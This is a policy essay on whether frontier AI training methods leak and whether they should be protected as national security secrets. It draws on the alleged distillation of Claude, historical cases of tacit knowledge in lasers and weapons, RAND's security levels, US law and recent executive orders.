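Anthropic says it identified the developers from internet addresses, account details and, in some cases, information from other companies. It traced some accounts to individual researchers at DeepSeek. But it hasn't published the underlying records, and it has an interest in the matter because it competes with the developers and supports export controls. None of the three developers had replied publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. Fortune (2026) treated the affair partly as a dispute over standard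 industry practice. Anthropic calls distillation a legitimate method and uses it to make smaller versions of its own models. It accused the three of breaking its terms of service and its ban on access from China.

The alleged campaigns differ greatly in size. Epoch AI uses an estimate of 10,000 tokens per exchange, which would give MiniMax about 130 billion tokens and DeepSeek about 1.5 billion. DeepSeek used about 4 billion tokens to distill R1 into smaller models. So MiniMax could have collected enough to improve its later training considerably, while DeepSeek's exchanges would have been useful mainly for narrow purposes.

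Distillation transfers a model's behaviour to a student model, especially worked solutions that the student can imitate. Anthropic describes one technique in which Claude was given a finished answer and asked to write out the reasoning behind it, which produces training examples for a reasoning model. How much the student learns depends on its size. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, while a student with 32 billion weights trained on R1's answers scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%.

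Distilling a model doesn't reveal how its developer chose the data, kept the training run stable or built verifiers. The student model's developer gets solutions to the problems it thought to ask about, and it can't use them to go far beyond the teacher. It needs its own RL environments and large training runs to do that. Distillation can supply some of the materials for these. Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers in place of a reward model, and that developers also collect tens of thousands of tasks for reinforcement learning. But a developer that relies on distillation depends on the teacher's developer to release better models. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

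Epoch AI roughly estimates that distillation lets a developer reach broadly similar abilities with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. Anthropic attributes the rapid progress of these Chinese developers "in significant part" to capabilities extracted from American models, but gives no measurement to support this.

Later tests of Moonshot's Kimi K3 fit the view that distillation has limits. AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 at hacking but was far behind the leading American models, which averaged about 76% on a test of exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the gap. One possible reason is that closed models often refuse to write such attacks, so a model trained on their outputs has few examples to copy. The tests can't confirm this, because the gap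 may also be due to Moonshot having less compute or putting less effort into hacking.

### What leaks first

Releasing a product shows that it can be built, so that fact gets out fastest. Paying customers can get the model's answers the same day. These two leaks may explain much of the four-month lag, and neither requires anyone to learn the recipe.

Of the parts of a recipe, short facts leak fastest. Tasks and environments bought from a vendor that also sells to rivals come next. Tacit knowledge spreads more slowly, because a new employee who understands unstable training runs can work on only a limited number of them.

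Infrastructure spreads even more slowly, since stolen documents don't supply the engineers and machines. Private tests, conversations with users, and records of failed experiments seem to leak least. They are too large for a departing employee to remember, developers rarely publish them, and a model's answers reveal almost nothing about them. An engineer who changes jobs might remember ten ideas that failed, but not the thousands of results that show at what size each one stopped working.

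This ranking is based on leaks that outsiders have heard about. A thief more careful than Ding might never appear in a court record, and a company may not know that a former employee has passed on a secret.

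## Has unwritten know-how slowed the spread of other technologies?

Companies have trained models on thousands of chips for only a few years, which is too short to show how long tacit knowledge can hold back a competitor, but lasers and weapons have longer histories.

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, an émigré chemist in Britain who feared that governments were taking control of science. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis (2013) explains that Polanyi was arguing against followers of J. D. Bernal, who wanted the state to plan research. Polanyi observed that "we can know more than we can tell", and reasoned that if scientists can't fully explain how they do their work, officials can't run it for them. Sociologists later used the idea to study how technical skills spread.

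### The TEA laser

In 1971 the sociologist Harry Collins visited seven British laboratories that had built, or were trying to build, a new kind of gas laser called the TEA laser. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced it in 1970. Its inventors had found a way to pass an even electrical discharge through gas at atmospheric pressure, where a discharge normally collapses into an arc. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days.

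Collins (1974) reported in *The TEA Set* that nobody he spoke to had built the TEA laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. Every laboratory that succeeded had learned from another that had a working laser, through visits, phone calls or exchanges of staff. Collins also heard of two failed attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser.

Physics Today's *Q&A* with Collins gives an example of what the documents lacked. A circuit diagram shows that a wire joins a large capacitor to the top electrode, but it doesn't show how short the wire has to be. Someone working from the diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, making the wire too long for the laser to work. A visitor to a successful laboratory would have seen a metal frame holding the capacitor close to the electrode. The need for a short wire was tacit only until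 someone noticed that the length mattered, after which it could be written down in one sentence.

Contact could also save a laboratory from unnecessary work. One laboratory had been given equations for the shape of the electrodes and the impression that they had to be very precise, and it found the electrodes impossible to make. Another British laboratory filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimated that contact between the laboratories could have saved about six months and £2,000.

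But some of the missing knowledge was secret. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that its articles always gave enough detail to prove its success, but not enough for anyone to repeat it. Other scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully without volunteering anything more. So not all the failures are evidence of tacit knowledge. Even when a later article gave scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, a laboratory that set out to follow it first phoned the authors to check the measurements.

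Collins also found that two laboratories, one British and one French, had been no more than six months behind the Canadians in building a more advanced version. The Canadians had kept both versions classified for about two years. Skilled groups could therefore reach the result on their own, even if they couldn't follow someone else's instructions.

Other skills have taken much longer to spread. Russian physicists measured how well sapphire sustains a vibration, and Western scientists didn't manage to repeat the measurements until 1999, about 20 years later. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) attributes at least part of the delay to tacit knowledge.

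### Copying the atomic bomb

The best-known study of tacit knowledge in weapons is MacKenzie and Spinardi's *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). It draws on the history of the first American bomb, interviews with nearly fifty current or retired staff of weapons laboratories, and the records of later national programmes. MacKenzie reprinted it in *Knowing Machines* (1996).

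The physicists who planned the Los Alamos laboratory in 1942 thought that designing a bomb would be fairly easy once they had the nuclear material. Their first plan was for 38 scientists and assistants. Less than three years later the laboratory had about 3,000 technical staff. The basic idea had hardly changed, but the staff had to learn how to refine and shape new metals, cast explosives without cracks or bubbles, and set them off almost simultaneously all around a plutonium core.

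By the late 1980s, nuclear weapon designers had computer programs of up to a million lines to predict an explosion, but they told MacKenzie and Spinardi that they still relied on judgement. They considered a prediction good if the measured explosive power came within 25% of it. New designers learned by working alongside experienced ones, and needed at least five years to become useful. One designer tried to put everything he knew into a secret textbook, but gave up. By one estimate, the United States had only about fifty good designers. The designers had a reason to stress judgement, since many opposed a ban on nuclear tests and considered testing essential for developing that judgement.

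The later national programmes are a more independent source of evidence:

| Country | Start | First test | Years | Earlier design to copy | Contact with earlier designers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | No | No |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | Yes | No |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No | No |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | About 9 | No | No |

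The physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a detailed diagram and description of the American plutonium bomb. Soviet scientists trying to copy it still had to repeat the calculations and experiments, and they had particular trouble with the explosives and detonators. The British had more than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos and who wrote a manual from memory. They knew the bomb's components but often not how to make them. For example, they couldn't stop the explosive charges from shrinking unevenly and had to fill the gaps with adhesive tape. They also changed the design twice, so their bomb was not a copy.

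These delays had other causes besides missing tacit knowledge. The Soviet Union had to create an atomic industry in a country devastated by war, and Britain had less money for producing nuclear material and struggled to get skilled staff released from other government work. France had neither a design to copy nor experienced weapon designers, yet it took no longer than Britain. More technical information was public by then, and the British test had helped persuade the French that a smaller country could build a bomb. The later national programmes also all seem to have succeeded in their first tests, which would be surprising if skill could only pass from person to person.

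Another American laboratory, Livermore, did fail at first. It opened in 1952 with access to Los Alamos's documents but few people who had designed a weapon. Its first two tests, in 1953, produced explosions so weak that one left the test tower standing. But Livermore had chosen an untried nuclear material, so the failures show that it is risky to try a new design without experience, more than that it is difficult to copy an old one.

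MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that the skill needed to design and make nuclear weapons could disappear if everyone stopped for long enough, perhaps two generations. Textbooks and diagrams would survive, but a later group would have to reinvent much of the work. They acknowledged that this would be easier than the first time, because people would know it was possible and could draw on skills from civilian nuclear power and other military work.

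Nobody has tested this prediction, because no complete halt has happened. In 1995 the United States began a programme to maintain its weapons without nuclear tests. Slate's *When Knowledge Is an Endangered Thing* reports that Linton Brooks, then head of the agency responsible, said the remaining staff who had taken a weapon from concept to deployment could all fit in one bus. However, the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works* describes how supercomputers and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion have helped the laboratories train a new generation. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, still includes the erosion of tacit knowledge among the changes that would make disarmament harder to reverse.

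### Designing a weapon and making one

An American government experiment in the 1960s suggests that people can design a basic nuclear bomb without contact with anyone who has built one. The laboratory that later became Livermore tested whether a few capable physicists could do it using only public information. It hired three who had recently finished their doctorates and had little or no experience of nuclear physics (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, *Nth Country Experiment*, 2019).

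The experiment ran from May 1964 to April 1967. The physicists chose implosion, the more difficult of the two basic methods, and after about three person-years of work they had a plutonium bomb design that the laboratory considered credible. According to the National Security Archive's *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's* (2003), they learned that their bomb, if built and tested, would have been about as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, reads the official report as saying that essentially no secrets remained in designing nuclear weapons.

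Nobody built the bomb, so the physicists never had to shape plutonium or cast explosives, tasks that had caused much of the trouble at Los Alamos and in Britain. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a strong role for tacit knowledge in basic design, but it didn't test manufacture. It also doesn't contradict the designers MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed, since most of them had worked on compact modern weapons with much less margin for error.

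Buying designs and equipment can shorten the work, but by less than expected. Pakistan reportedly received a tested Chinese design and enough enriched uranium for two bombs, but its scientists still needed several years to master implosion. Dennis thinks the gift did little to speed up the programme. Iraq bought a lot of equipment, but Mackenzie and Spinardi note in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that its staff needed time to learn to operate it. Iraq had not finished a weapon by its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. Libya was reportedly promised a complete system for making nuclear weapons, but it isn't clear that anyone in the country could have used it.

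Pakistan eventually succeeded, and Mackenzie and Spinardi accept that people willing to take short cuts might build a crude bomb fairly quickly. South Africa did so to some extent. Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge makes a programme slower, more expensive and more likely to fail early on, but doesn't usually stop it.

He also points out that skills can become products. When biologists first used the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA, each laboratory depended on a technician with a knack for it. Laboratories now buy a machine and train people to use it, so newcomers no longer need to learn the skill from an expert.

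### Biological weapons

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a researcher at George Mason University, argues that biological weapons are much harder to develop than governments often assume. Her 2014 book *Barriers to Bioweapons* draws on archives and interviews with former American and Soviet weapons scientists. She finds that programmes rarely achieved what their sponsors expected, however much they spent. Her cases include the American, Soviet, Iraqi and South African programmes and the one run by the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo.

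Ouagrham-Gormley gives much of the blame to organisation. In an earlier article with the same main title, she argues that results depend on how managers divide the work and whether the social environment helps people learn from each other. Secret programmes suffer most, because people who are kept apart can't share what they know. This makes it hard to tell how much a programme lacked skill and how much it wasted the skill it had. Explaining Meta's failure in 2025 raises the same problem.

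Ouagrham-Gormley doubts that AI removes the barrier. According to a George Mason University summary (2024), she thinks new tools create new problems that take new expertise to solve. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), by Hong and colleagues, reports a trial that randomly assigned novices to do laboratory tasks in synthetic biology with or without a language model. Of those with a model, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without.

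The best models could already outperform experts on written tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. The trial suggests that they still gave beginners little practical help, although so few people finished in either group that it could have missed a moderate benefit. It also used models from mid-2025, so it doesn't show how much today's models would help. The few earlier trials of hands-on laboratory work were short or had ten or fewer participants.

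### How far the comparison carries to training models

Training a model involves much less manual skill. Someone building a laser has to position the capacitor by hand, but a developer can download another team's training code exactly as the team wrote it. Code can also correct a misleading paper, as RegMix's did. An AI agent can run the code itself, whereas the models in the biology trial could only advise a person at a bench.

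Software also makes it easy to turn skill into a product, as Hugging Face did with its repair for the SmolLM3 seed fault. But exact copying doesn't always work, because settings such as the K2 Team's thresholds for loss spikes may not suit another run, and a new cluster can have faults that the old one didn't.

AI researchers also change employers far more easily than weapons designers do, because countries have tried to stop people from moving between nuclear programmes. Collins traced twelve transfers of knowledge between laser laboratories, and four of them involved someone working at another laboratory for an extended period. If people take tacit knowledge with them when they move, it should spread much faster between AI companies than it did between nuclear states.

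Small training experiments are quick and cheap, but nuclear designers also had cheaper substitutes for a full test, including computer programs and implosions without nuclear fuel. In both fields, the substitutes can miss effects that appear only at full scale. Many modern bombs use a small amount of fusion fuel to strengthen the fission explosion, but the fusion starts only after the explosion has begun, so designers can't easily reproduce it in a laboratory. Similarly, small training runs misled Microsoft about which data mixture was better.

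The closest similarity is therefore between nuclear tests and the largest training runs. Both are too expensive to repeat often, and people have to judge beforehand which predictions to trust. Companies do so few of these runs that few engineers get much practice at judging this.

An engineer can learn more from a training run than a weapons designer can from a nuclear test. An explosion destroys nearby instruments almost immediately, and designers mostly have to infer what happened inside from a combined result. A training team can record the loss at every step, save checkpoints and repeat the part where something went wrong. It can also share those records, as the K2 Team did.

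This history suggests that tacit knowledge is more likely to slow a newcomer's first very large runs than to keep it from catching up. A company with a large cluster can practise and hire experienced people. A company without access to one can study published logs and train small models, but it cannot practise on the largest runs.

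## Should frontier training secrets be treated as national security information?

American law has treated nuclear weapon designs as secret since 1946, even when a private citizen works them out. No similar law covers methods for training AI models. A company can publish its methods or keep them secret, and if someone takes them, its main remedy is a trade-secret case.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument for stronger protection in "Lock Down the Labs", a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected companies to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do people's intellectual work, within a few years. He thought the methods for building it would become the United States' most important defence secrets.

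### The case for protection

The argument starts from how much compute the secrets save. Aschenbrenner assumed that training methods improve by about half an order of magnitude a year, so that each year developers need about a third as much compute for the same result. At that rate, a rival whose methods are two years out of date would need 10 times as much compute as the leader, and one four years behind would need 100 times as much. He guessed that American export controls on chips had roughly tripled the cost of compute for Chinese developers. About a year's worth of leaked methods would therefore cancel the effect of those controls.

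His rate is close to the central estimates from later research, but he also expected American companies to pull years ahead if they kept their secrets. Open-weight models, many of them Chinese, lag by only four months on average. This doesn't show that the secrets leaked, because rivals can also catch up by rediscovery or distillation.

A thief who steals a model's weights gets one model, which newer models will soon surpass. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues at RAND point out that a stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. For example, anyone who had obtained the technique of training models on human preferences before its inventors published it could have kept using it in successive generations of models. Aschenbrenner therefore wanted companies to secure their methods years before they needed the same level of security for their weights.

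There is good evidence that people try to obtain these secrets, though not always that a government sent them. Ding stole secrets from Google, and in October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, for allegedly hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. The room was used to discuss unpublished research and other confidential matters, according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*. Jay Clayton, who chairs the White House's new Super Intelligence Force, cited the case when he warned of commercial and state espionage, but did not claim that a state was behind it.

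It is harder to judge how well companies protect themselves. In 2024 Aschenbrenner, a former insider arguing for change, wrote that thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, with almost no background checks or separation between teams. Security seems to have improved since then. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that OpenAI has hired from the CIA. But in *After Mythos*, a 2026 memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Rosen and Covino still consider most leading developers vulnerable to capable states and criminals.

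Rosen and Covino want the government to help protect model weights, algorithmic insights and training data. They recommend technical standards for high-security data centres, a small pilot project to find out what strong security costs, and voluntary help from the National Security Agency (NSA) in detecting threats. They do not propose classifying anything. A government can accept that training secrets matter to national security and still leave them in private hands.

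### What protection would take

The RAND study sets out five security levels, each meant to stop a stronger attacker. Its authors drew on a literature review and on the judgements of 20 experts. The table gives the rough size of the operation each level should withstand:

| Level | Attacker | People, time and budget | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Software that detects intrusions |
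| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | Encrypted devices, staff training, informal limits on sharing |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million | Formal compartments, checks for insider theft, no personal devices |
| 4 | Leading state agencies in their standard operations | 100 people, a year, $10 million | Isolated networks, two-person access, limits on travel |
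| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | Vetted staff, work only at secure sites |

Each level includes the measures from the levels below it and the corresponding protection for model weights. The RAND team is less confident about the top level, saying only that it could plausibly be claimed to stop most such operations.

The main principle is *compartmentalisation*, dividing information so that each person can reach only what their work requires. For instance, a developer might separate its data mixture, reward design and training software, and let few people see all three. At level 2, developers do this informally by sharing sensitive research only with the teams that need it.

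At Level 3, the company formalises the arrangement. It labels documents by sensitivity, gives each compartment a code name and a list of authorised people, and uses software to enforce the list. It watches for information moving between compartments and for unusual behaviour by staff. It also screens new employees and audits the outside software it relies on. Staff would notice these restrictions, but the RAND team thinks a company could adopt them and still operate more or less normally.

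Levels 4 and 5 would change daily research much more. At level 4, researchers would do sensitive work on networks with no outside connection and could work remotely only from approved locations. The company would review their publications, require them to report certain relationships and restrict their foreign travel. It would also ban AI coding assistants that run on outside servers. OpenAI or Anthropic could run its own assistant inside the secure network, but a smaller developer that rents one might have to give it up.

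At level 5, all work on the most protected insights would take place at approved sites, possibly with living quarters for staff. Nobody could belong to more than one of the top compartments. The company would buy equipment for different compartments through separate suppliers, so that one compromised supplier could not expose every compartment.

A company might not manage all this alone. Level 5 calls for staff with security clearances or equivalent vetting, and for shielded buildings that can take years to build and approve. Aschenbrenner adds that only a government can threaten leakers with prison and has enough experience defending against foreign intelligence agencies.

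Guarding a few important files would be much cheaper, but valuable insights are no easier to guard than others. Some can leak in a conversation, which a technical barrier around a server doesn't prevent. The experts RAND consulted worried most about people, including employees who accidentally say too much at a conference.

Aschenbrenner thinks the problem is manageable because only dozens of people need to know how a given breakthrough works in detail. He compares AI developers to trading firms, which keep their strategies secret even though an employee could explain enough in an hour to make them worthless. The comparison is encouraging for levels 2 and 3, where the threats are rivals, criminals and disloyal staff, but it is little evidence of whether a company could resist a thousand people working for a foreign government.

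Strict compartments could also damage the research they protect, as they did in the secret weapons programmes that Ouagrham-Gormley studied. The RAND team acknowledges that level 5 would be particularly difficult for AI researchers, who often need to combine insights from several areas.

The experts with intelligence backgrounds mostly considered the top levels' shielded rooms and similar physical measures essential for defending against states, while some cybersecurity specialists doubted that these measures justified their cost. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take no position on which insights companies should protect, but note that a company might reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its methods.

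### What existing law could reach

The United States has several laws for keeping technical information secret, but Congress wrote none of them with AI training in mind:

| Legal tool | What it covers | Why most training secrets fall outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Information the government owns, produces or controls | Companies develop the methods themselves |
| Atomic Energy Act | Nuclear weapons, nuclear material and its use for energy | The subject is different |
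| Invention Secrecy Act | Inventions in patent applications | A company can simply not apply for a patent |
| Export controls | Technology that leaves the country or reaches certain foreign nationals | Few methods are specifically listed, and published work is exempt |

A 2009 executive order lets officials classify scientific and technical information, but only if the government owns or controls it, or someone produced it for the government. A data mixture that a company developed with its own money does not qualify. If the Pentagon paid the company to train a model for military use, however, the contract could make the resulting methods classified without any new law.

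The Atomic Energy Act, by contrast, defines "restricted data" by subject, so information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, whether or not the government was involved. Lawyers call such information "born secret". A training recipe for a model that designs warheads might contain restricted data, but an ordinary recipe would not.

Congress could create a similar category for AI, but it would have trouble drawing the boundary. Few people outside government have a reason to design a nuclear weapon, whereas companies use frontier training methods to build models that translate documents, write software or answer medical questions. Universities teach and study many of these methods. A broad definition would make it illegal to discuss much ordinary research, and a narrow one would soon be out of date.

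The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets officials order a private inventor to keep an invention secret if publishing the patent application would harm national security. Officials can renew the order each year, and the inventor can ask for compensation. In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, received such an order after he applied to patent an encryption device. Officials withdrew the order within months, after protests. The Act gives the government no power over a company that never applies for a patent, and a company that wants to keep a method secret has little reason to apply, because the patent would disclose it.

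Export controls are the closest fit. The Commerce Department can require a licence before anyone sends listed technology abroad, and "technology" includes the information needed to develop a product. Under the *deemed export* rule, showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. An American developer might therefore need a licence to let a Chinese engineer on a work visa read a controlled recipe in its San Francisco office.

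Most AI training methods are not on the export control list. Companies still need a licence to send unlisted technology to embargoed countries or to firms on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which has included Z.ai since January 2025. To control a method's export to everyone else, the government would have to publish a description of it. Regulators could describe a chip by its speed without revealing how to make it, but a precise description of a training method might tell readers how to use it.

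The controls also exempt published information and fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and have not agreed to restrict. A company's secret recipe qualifies for neither exemption, so an employee who secretly sends it to Beijing can be punished under export controls. But the controls would generally stop applying if the company published the recipe online, which it remains free to do.

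The deemed export rule also does not apply to permanent residents. Mint's *AI national security threat* describes Alfozan as a Saudi citizen with permanent residence in the United States. OpenAI would not have needed a licence to show him controlled technology, so it would have had to rely on its own vetting and monitoring.

The government has tried to control a closely related asset, the weights of finished models. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required a licence to send the weights of the most powerful models to most countries. The rule exempted open-weight models and covered only those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, at least fourteen times as much compute as Microsoft used for MAI-Thinking-1. In May, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. Regulators could use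 a count of operations to decide which models the rule covered, but no comparable measure exists for the importance of a training method.

### Free speech

Any law that stopped people from publishing training methods would also raise a constitutional problem. The First Amendment makes American courts very suspicious of *prior restraint*, in which the government forbids publication in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. Courts reached different conclusions in two cases about technical secrets, and neither case produced a final ruling from a higher court.

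In 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had pieced the design together from public sources and interviews. The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act, and a federal judge blocked publication because he thought it could do grave harm. Six months later, a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter containing similar information. The government dropped its case, and the magazine published the article.

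Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, brought the other case in the 1990s. Export rules required him to get a licence before putting his encryption program's source code online. A panel of appeal judges decided in 1999 that source code can be protected speech and that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint. The full court agreed to rehear the case, which cancelled the panel's opinion. The government then relaxed its rules, and the case ended without a decision on the main question.

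Training recipes resemble Bernstein's encryption program more than Morland's article on the hydrogen bomb. They consist of text, numbers and code, and most of their uses are harmless. The government would probably have to show that a particular method would lead to grave and immediate harm to justify banning its publication. That would be hard to show for a better data mixture, because it makes a model somewhat more capable at many things.

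People who agree to keep secrets have much weaker legal protection when they publish than independent researchers do. The Supreme Court ruled in 1980 that Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, had broken his contract by publishing a book without the agency's approval, even though the government did not claim that the book contained classified information. An AI developer can also bind its employees to secrecy by contract. A secrecy system based on employment terms and government contracts would therefore be easier to defend in court than one that restricted what independent researchers could publish.

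### Where American policy stands

So far the US government has offered help to companies and has not classified their methods. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). One of its stated aims is to protect American intellectual property from theft by adversaries, but none of its instructions to agencies deals with training secrets.

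The order instead sets up a review of finished models. The NSA and other agencies must develop a classified test of how good models are at hacking, and the NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order states that these provisions do not authorise mandatory licences for developing or publishing models.

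Agencies had 60 days, until the start of August, to design the review framework. In mid-October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the administration had still not published it. Outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether developers could share those models with other governments. Conner calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system, despite the order's wording. If he is right, the government has gained influence over releases but no new control over how companies guard their recipes.

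The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed three days after the order, is more relevant to training secrets. It requires defence, energy and intelligence officials to form partnerships with willing companies within 120 days, by early October. The agencies may share intelligence about threats, help to vet staff, run mock attacks and strengthen the security of data centres. These are among the kinds of help RAND thinks companies would need from the government at the higher levels.

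The memorandum also provides for a classified annex within 90 days, which could contain stronger measures, though outsiders cannot tell. Under another provision, American intelligence agencies must prioritize collecting information on foreign AI technology. The United States evidently expects to learn something useful from other countries' developers, and has reason to assume that those countries expect the same from American developers.

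Later developments have not changed the basic approach. At its first meeting in October, the Super Intelligence Force set up work on reporting and responding to risks, protecting infrastructure, and law enforcement. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a guide to the order for members of Congress, describes bills on testing and transparency. These bills aim to give the government more information about models, rather than to keep training methods from foreign rivals.

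### Keeping a lead or limiting everyone

National secrecy would still let American companies develop their methods as fast as they could. Some researchers want to restrict the development itself. In November 2025 the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that considers superintelligent AI a threat to human survival, published a draft international agreement to do this.

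MIRI's draft would limit the size of training runs and require monitoring of large collections of AI chips. It would also restrict research into better training methods. If methods improved at the rate Aschenbrenner estimates, then after two years a run within the limit would match one that uses ten times as much computing power with today's methods. The proposal therefore treats a new training method as a danger no matter who discovers it, including an American company.

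National secrecy can conflict with a treaty, because a country would be hiding its best methods from its rivals while having to convince them that it was not secretly developing such methods. Inspectors can look for large buildings full of chips, but a small team studying algorithms is much harder to find, especially under level 5 security. Countries could agree to let inspectors see the work under strict confidentiality, but then the inspectors would learn the secrets.

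A treaty like this also lacks political support in Washington. In September 2026, Trump rejected calls for AI regulation in his address to the United Nations, according to Mint. Secrecy is easier to adopt because one country can do it alone. But it doesn't address MIRI's worry, since an American company could keep its methods secret and still build a system it couldn't control.

### Objections and replies

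Strict secrecy could shut some of the best AI researchers out of the most important work, because many researchers in the United States were born abroad and security clearances normally require citizenship. In November 2026 Amy Kremer, who chairs the campaign group Humans First, described foreign nationals at AI companies as a national security risk. But nationality is a poor guide to who will leak. Klaus Fuchs, who was born in Germany, gave the Soviet Union the plutonium bomb's design, but Theodore Hall, who also passed it secrets from Los Alamos, was born in New York. Leo Szilard, the physicist who campaigned hardest for secrecy about nuclear fission, was an immigrant from Hungary.

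Excluding researchers can spread knowledge. In 1950 the United States revoked the security clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist in California, and five years later it let him leave for China, where he went on to lead the country's missile programme. Supporters of secrecy can reply that a company could vet individuals thoroughly without excluding whole nationalities, and RAND's level 5 allows an alternative to formal clearance. This reply is convincing only if vetting is fast enough that good researchers don't take jobs elsewhere while they wait.

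Secrecy would also make it harder for outsiders to find mistakes. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, complains that the government does not have to give Congress an unclassified summary of its model tests. The public also cannot obtain the results through freedom of information requests. Classifying training methods would extend this secrecy to how companies build their models, including whether they trained them on pirated books or rewarded dangerous behaviour.

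A government could reduce this harm by protecting only the details that help a competitor. The public can learn that a company used copyrighted books without learning its mixture weights, and a cleared inspector can check a reward system without publishing it. RAND includes protection for whistleblowers as early as level 2. Someone would still have to decide which details to protect, and a company would want to include its embarrassing mistakes.

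Classifying training secrets might also concentrate power. Hickok notes that the NSA, an intelligence agency, would help choose which outside organisations get early access to the strongest models. Requiring cleared staff and approved buildings would favour companies that could already afford them, and a start-up might be unable to hire anyone who was allowed to know the best methods. The government would also gain influence over the few companies that remained. The June memorandum directs agencies to cancel contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, so even companies in a voluntary partnership would face some pressure.

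Aschenbrenner answers that the alternative is worse, because the secrets would otherwise go to authoritarian governments. This is a reasonable argument for preventing theft, but a weaker one for letting the executive branch control who may do research. Ordinary company security at level 3 would stop many thieves without requiring the government to decide which companies may compete.

Foreign researchers may rediscover what Americans hide, as British and French groups did with Canada's classified laser. Secrecy can still delay them when rediscovery is expensive. In 1940 Enrico Fermi found that graphite was suitable for a nuclear reactor, and Leo Szilard persuaded him not to publish. German physicists made a faulty measurement, rejected graphite and relied on scarce heavy water. Historians disagree about how much this delayed the Germans, but publishing Fermi's result would have exposed their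 error. Keeping AI companies' records of failed experiments secret could also gain time, since a rival could use them to learn what not to try.

The hardest objection to answer with confidence is that strict security would slow American research. Aschenbrenner thinks a 10% slowdown is well worth accepting, because keeping 90% of the speed is better than losing the whole advantage to theft. He admits that no company wants to slow down alone, because its domestic competitors would overtake it, so he argues for common standards. He also expects the government to demand strict security eventually, and thinks companies would lose more time if they had to introduce it all at once.

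A simple formula shows when he is right:

A = 10^(g(1 − f)L)

The leader's advantage can be measured as the multiple of compute a rival needs to make up for older methods. It depends on how fast methods improve, how much security slows research, and how long rivals take to learn each method. At Aschenbrenner's rate of 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, with no slowdown and a four-month delay before rivals learn each method, the advantage is about 1.5. If security slows research by 10% but lengthens the delay to a year, the advantage rises to 2.8. With a 50% slowdown and the same one-year delay, it is 1.8, so secrecy still helps the leader stay ahead, although its own models improve only half as fast.

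Security helps the leader only if it lengthens the delay, L, enough to make up for the slowdown. If rivals mostly learn by rediscovery, by reading papers or by copying a model's answers, L may hardly change, and the leader slows down for little benefit. With a 10% slowdown, L has to grow by about a ninth to restore the original advantage, for example from four months to about four and a half. With a 50% slowdown, it has to double. Nobody has measured how much either level 3 or level 5 would slow an AI company or delay its rivals, but level 3 would need a much smaller increase in L to break even.
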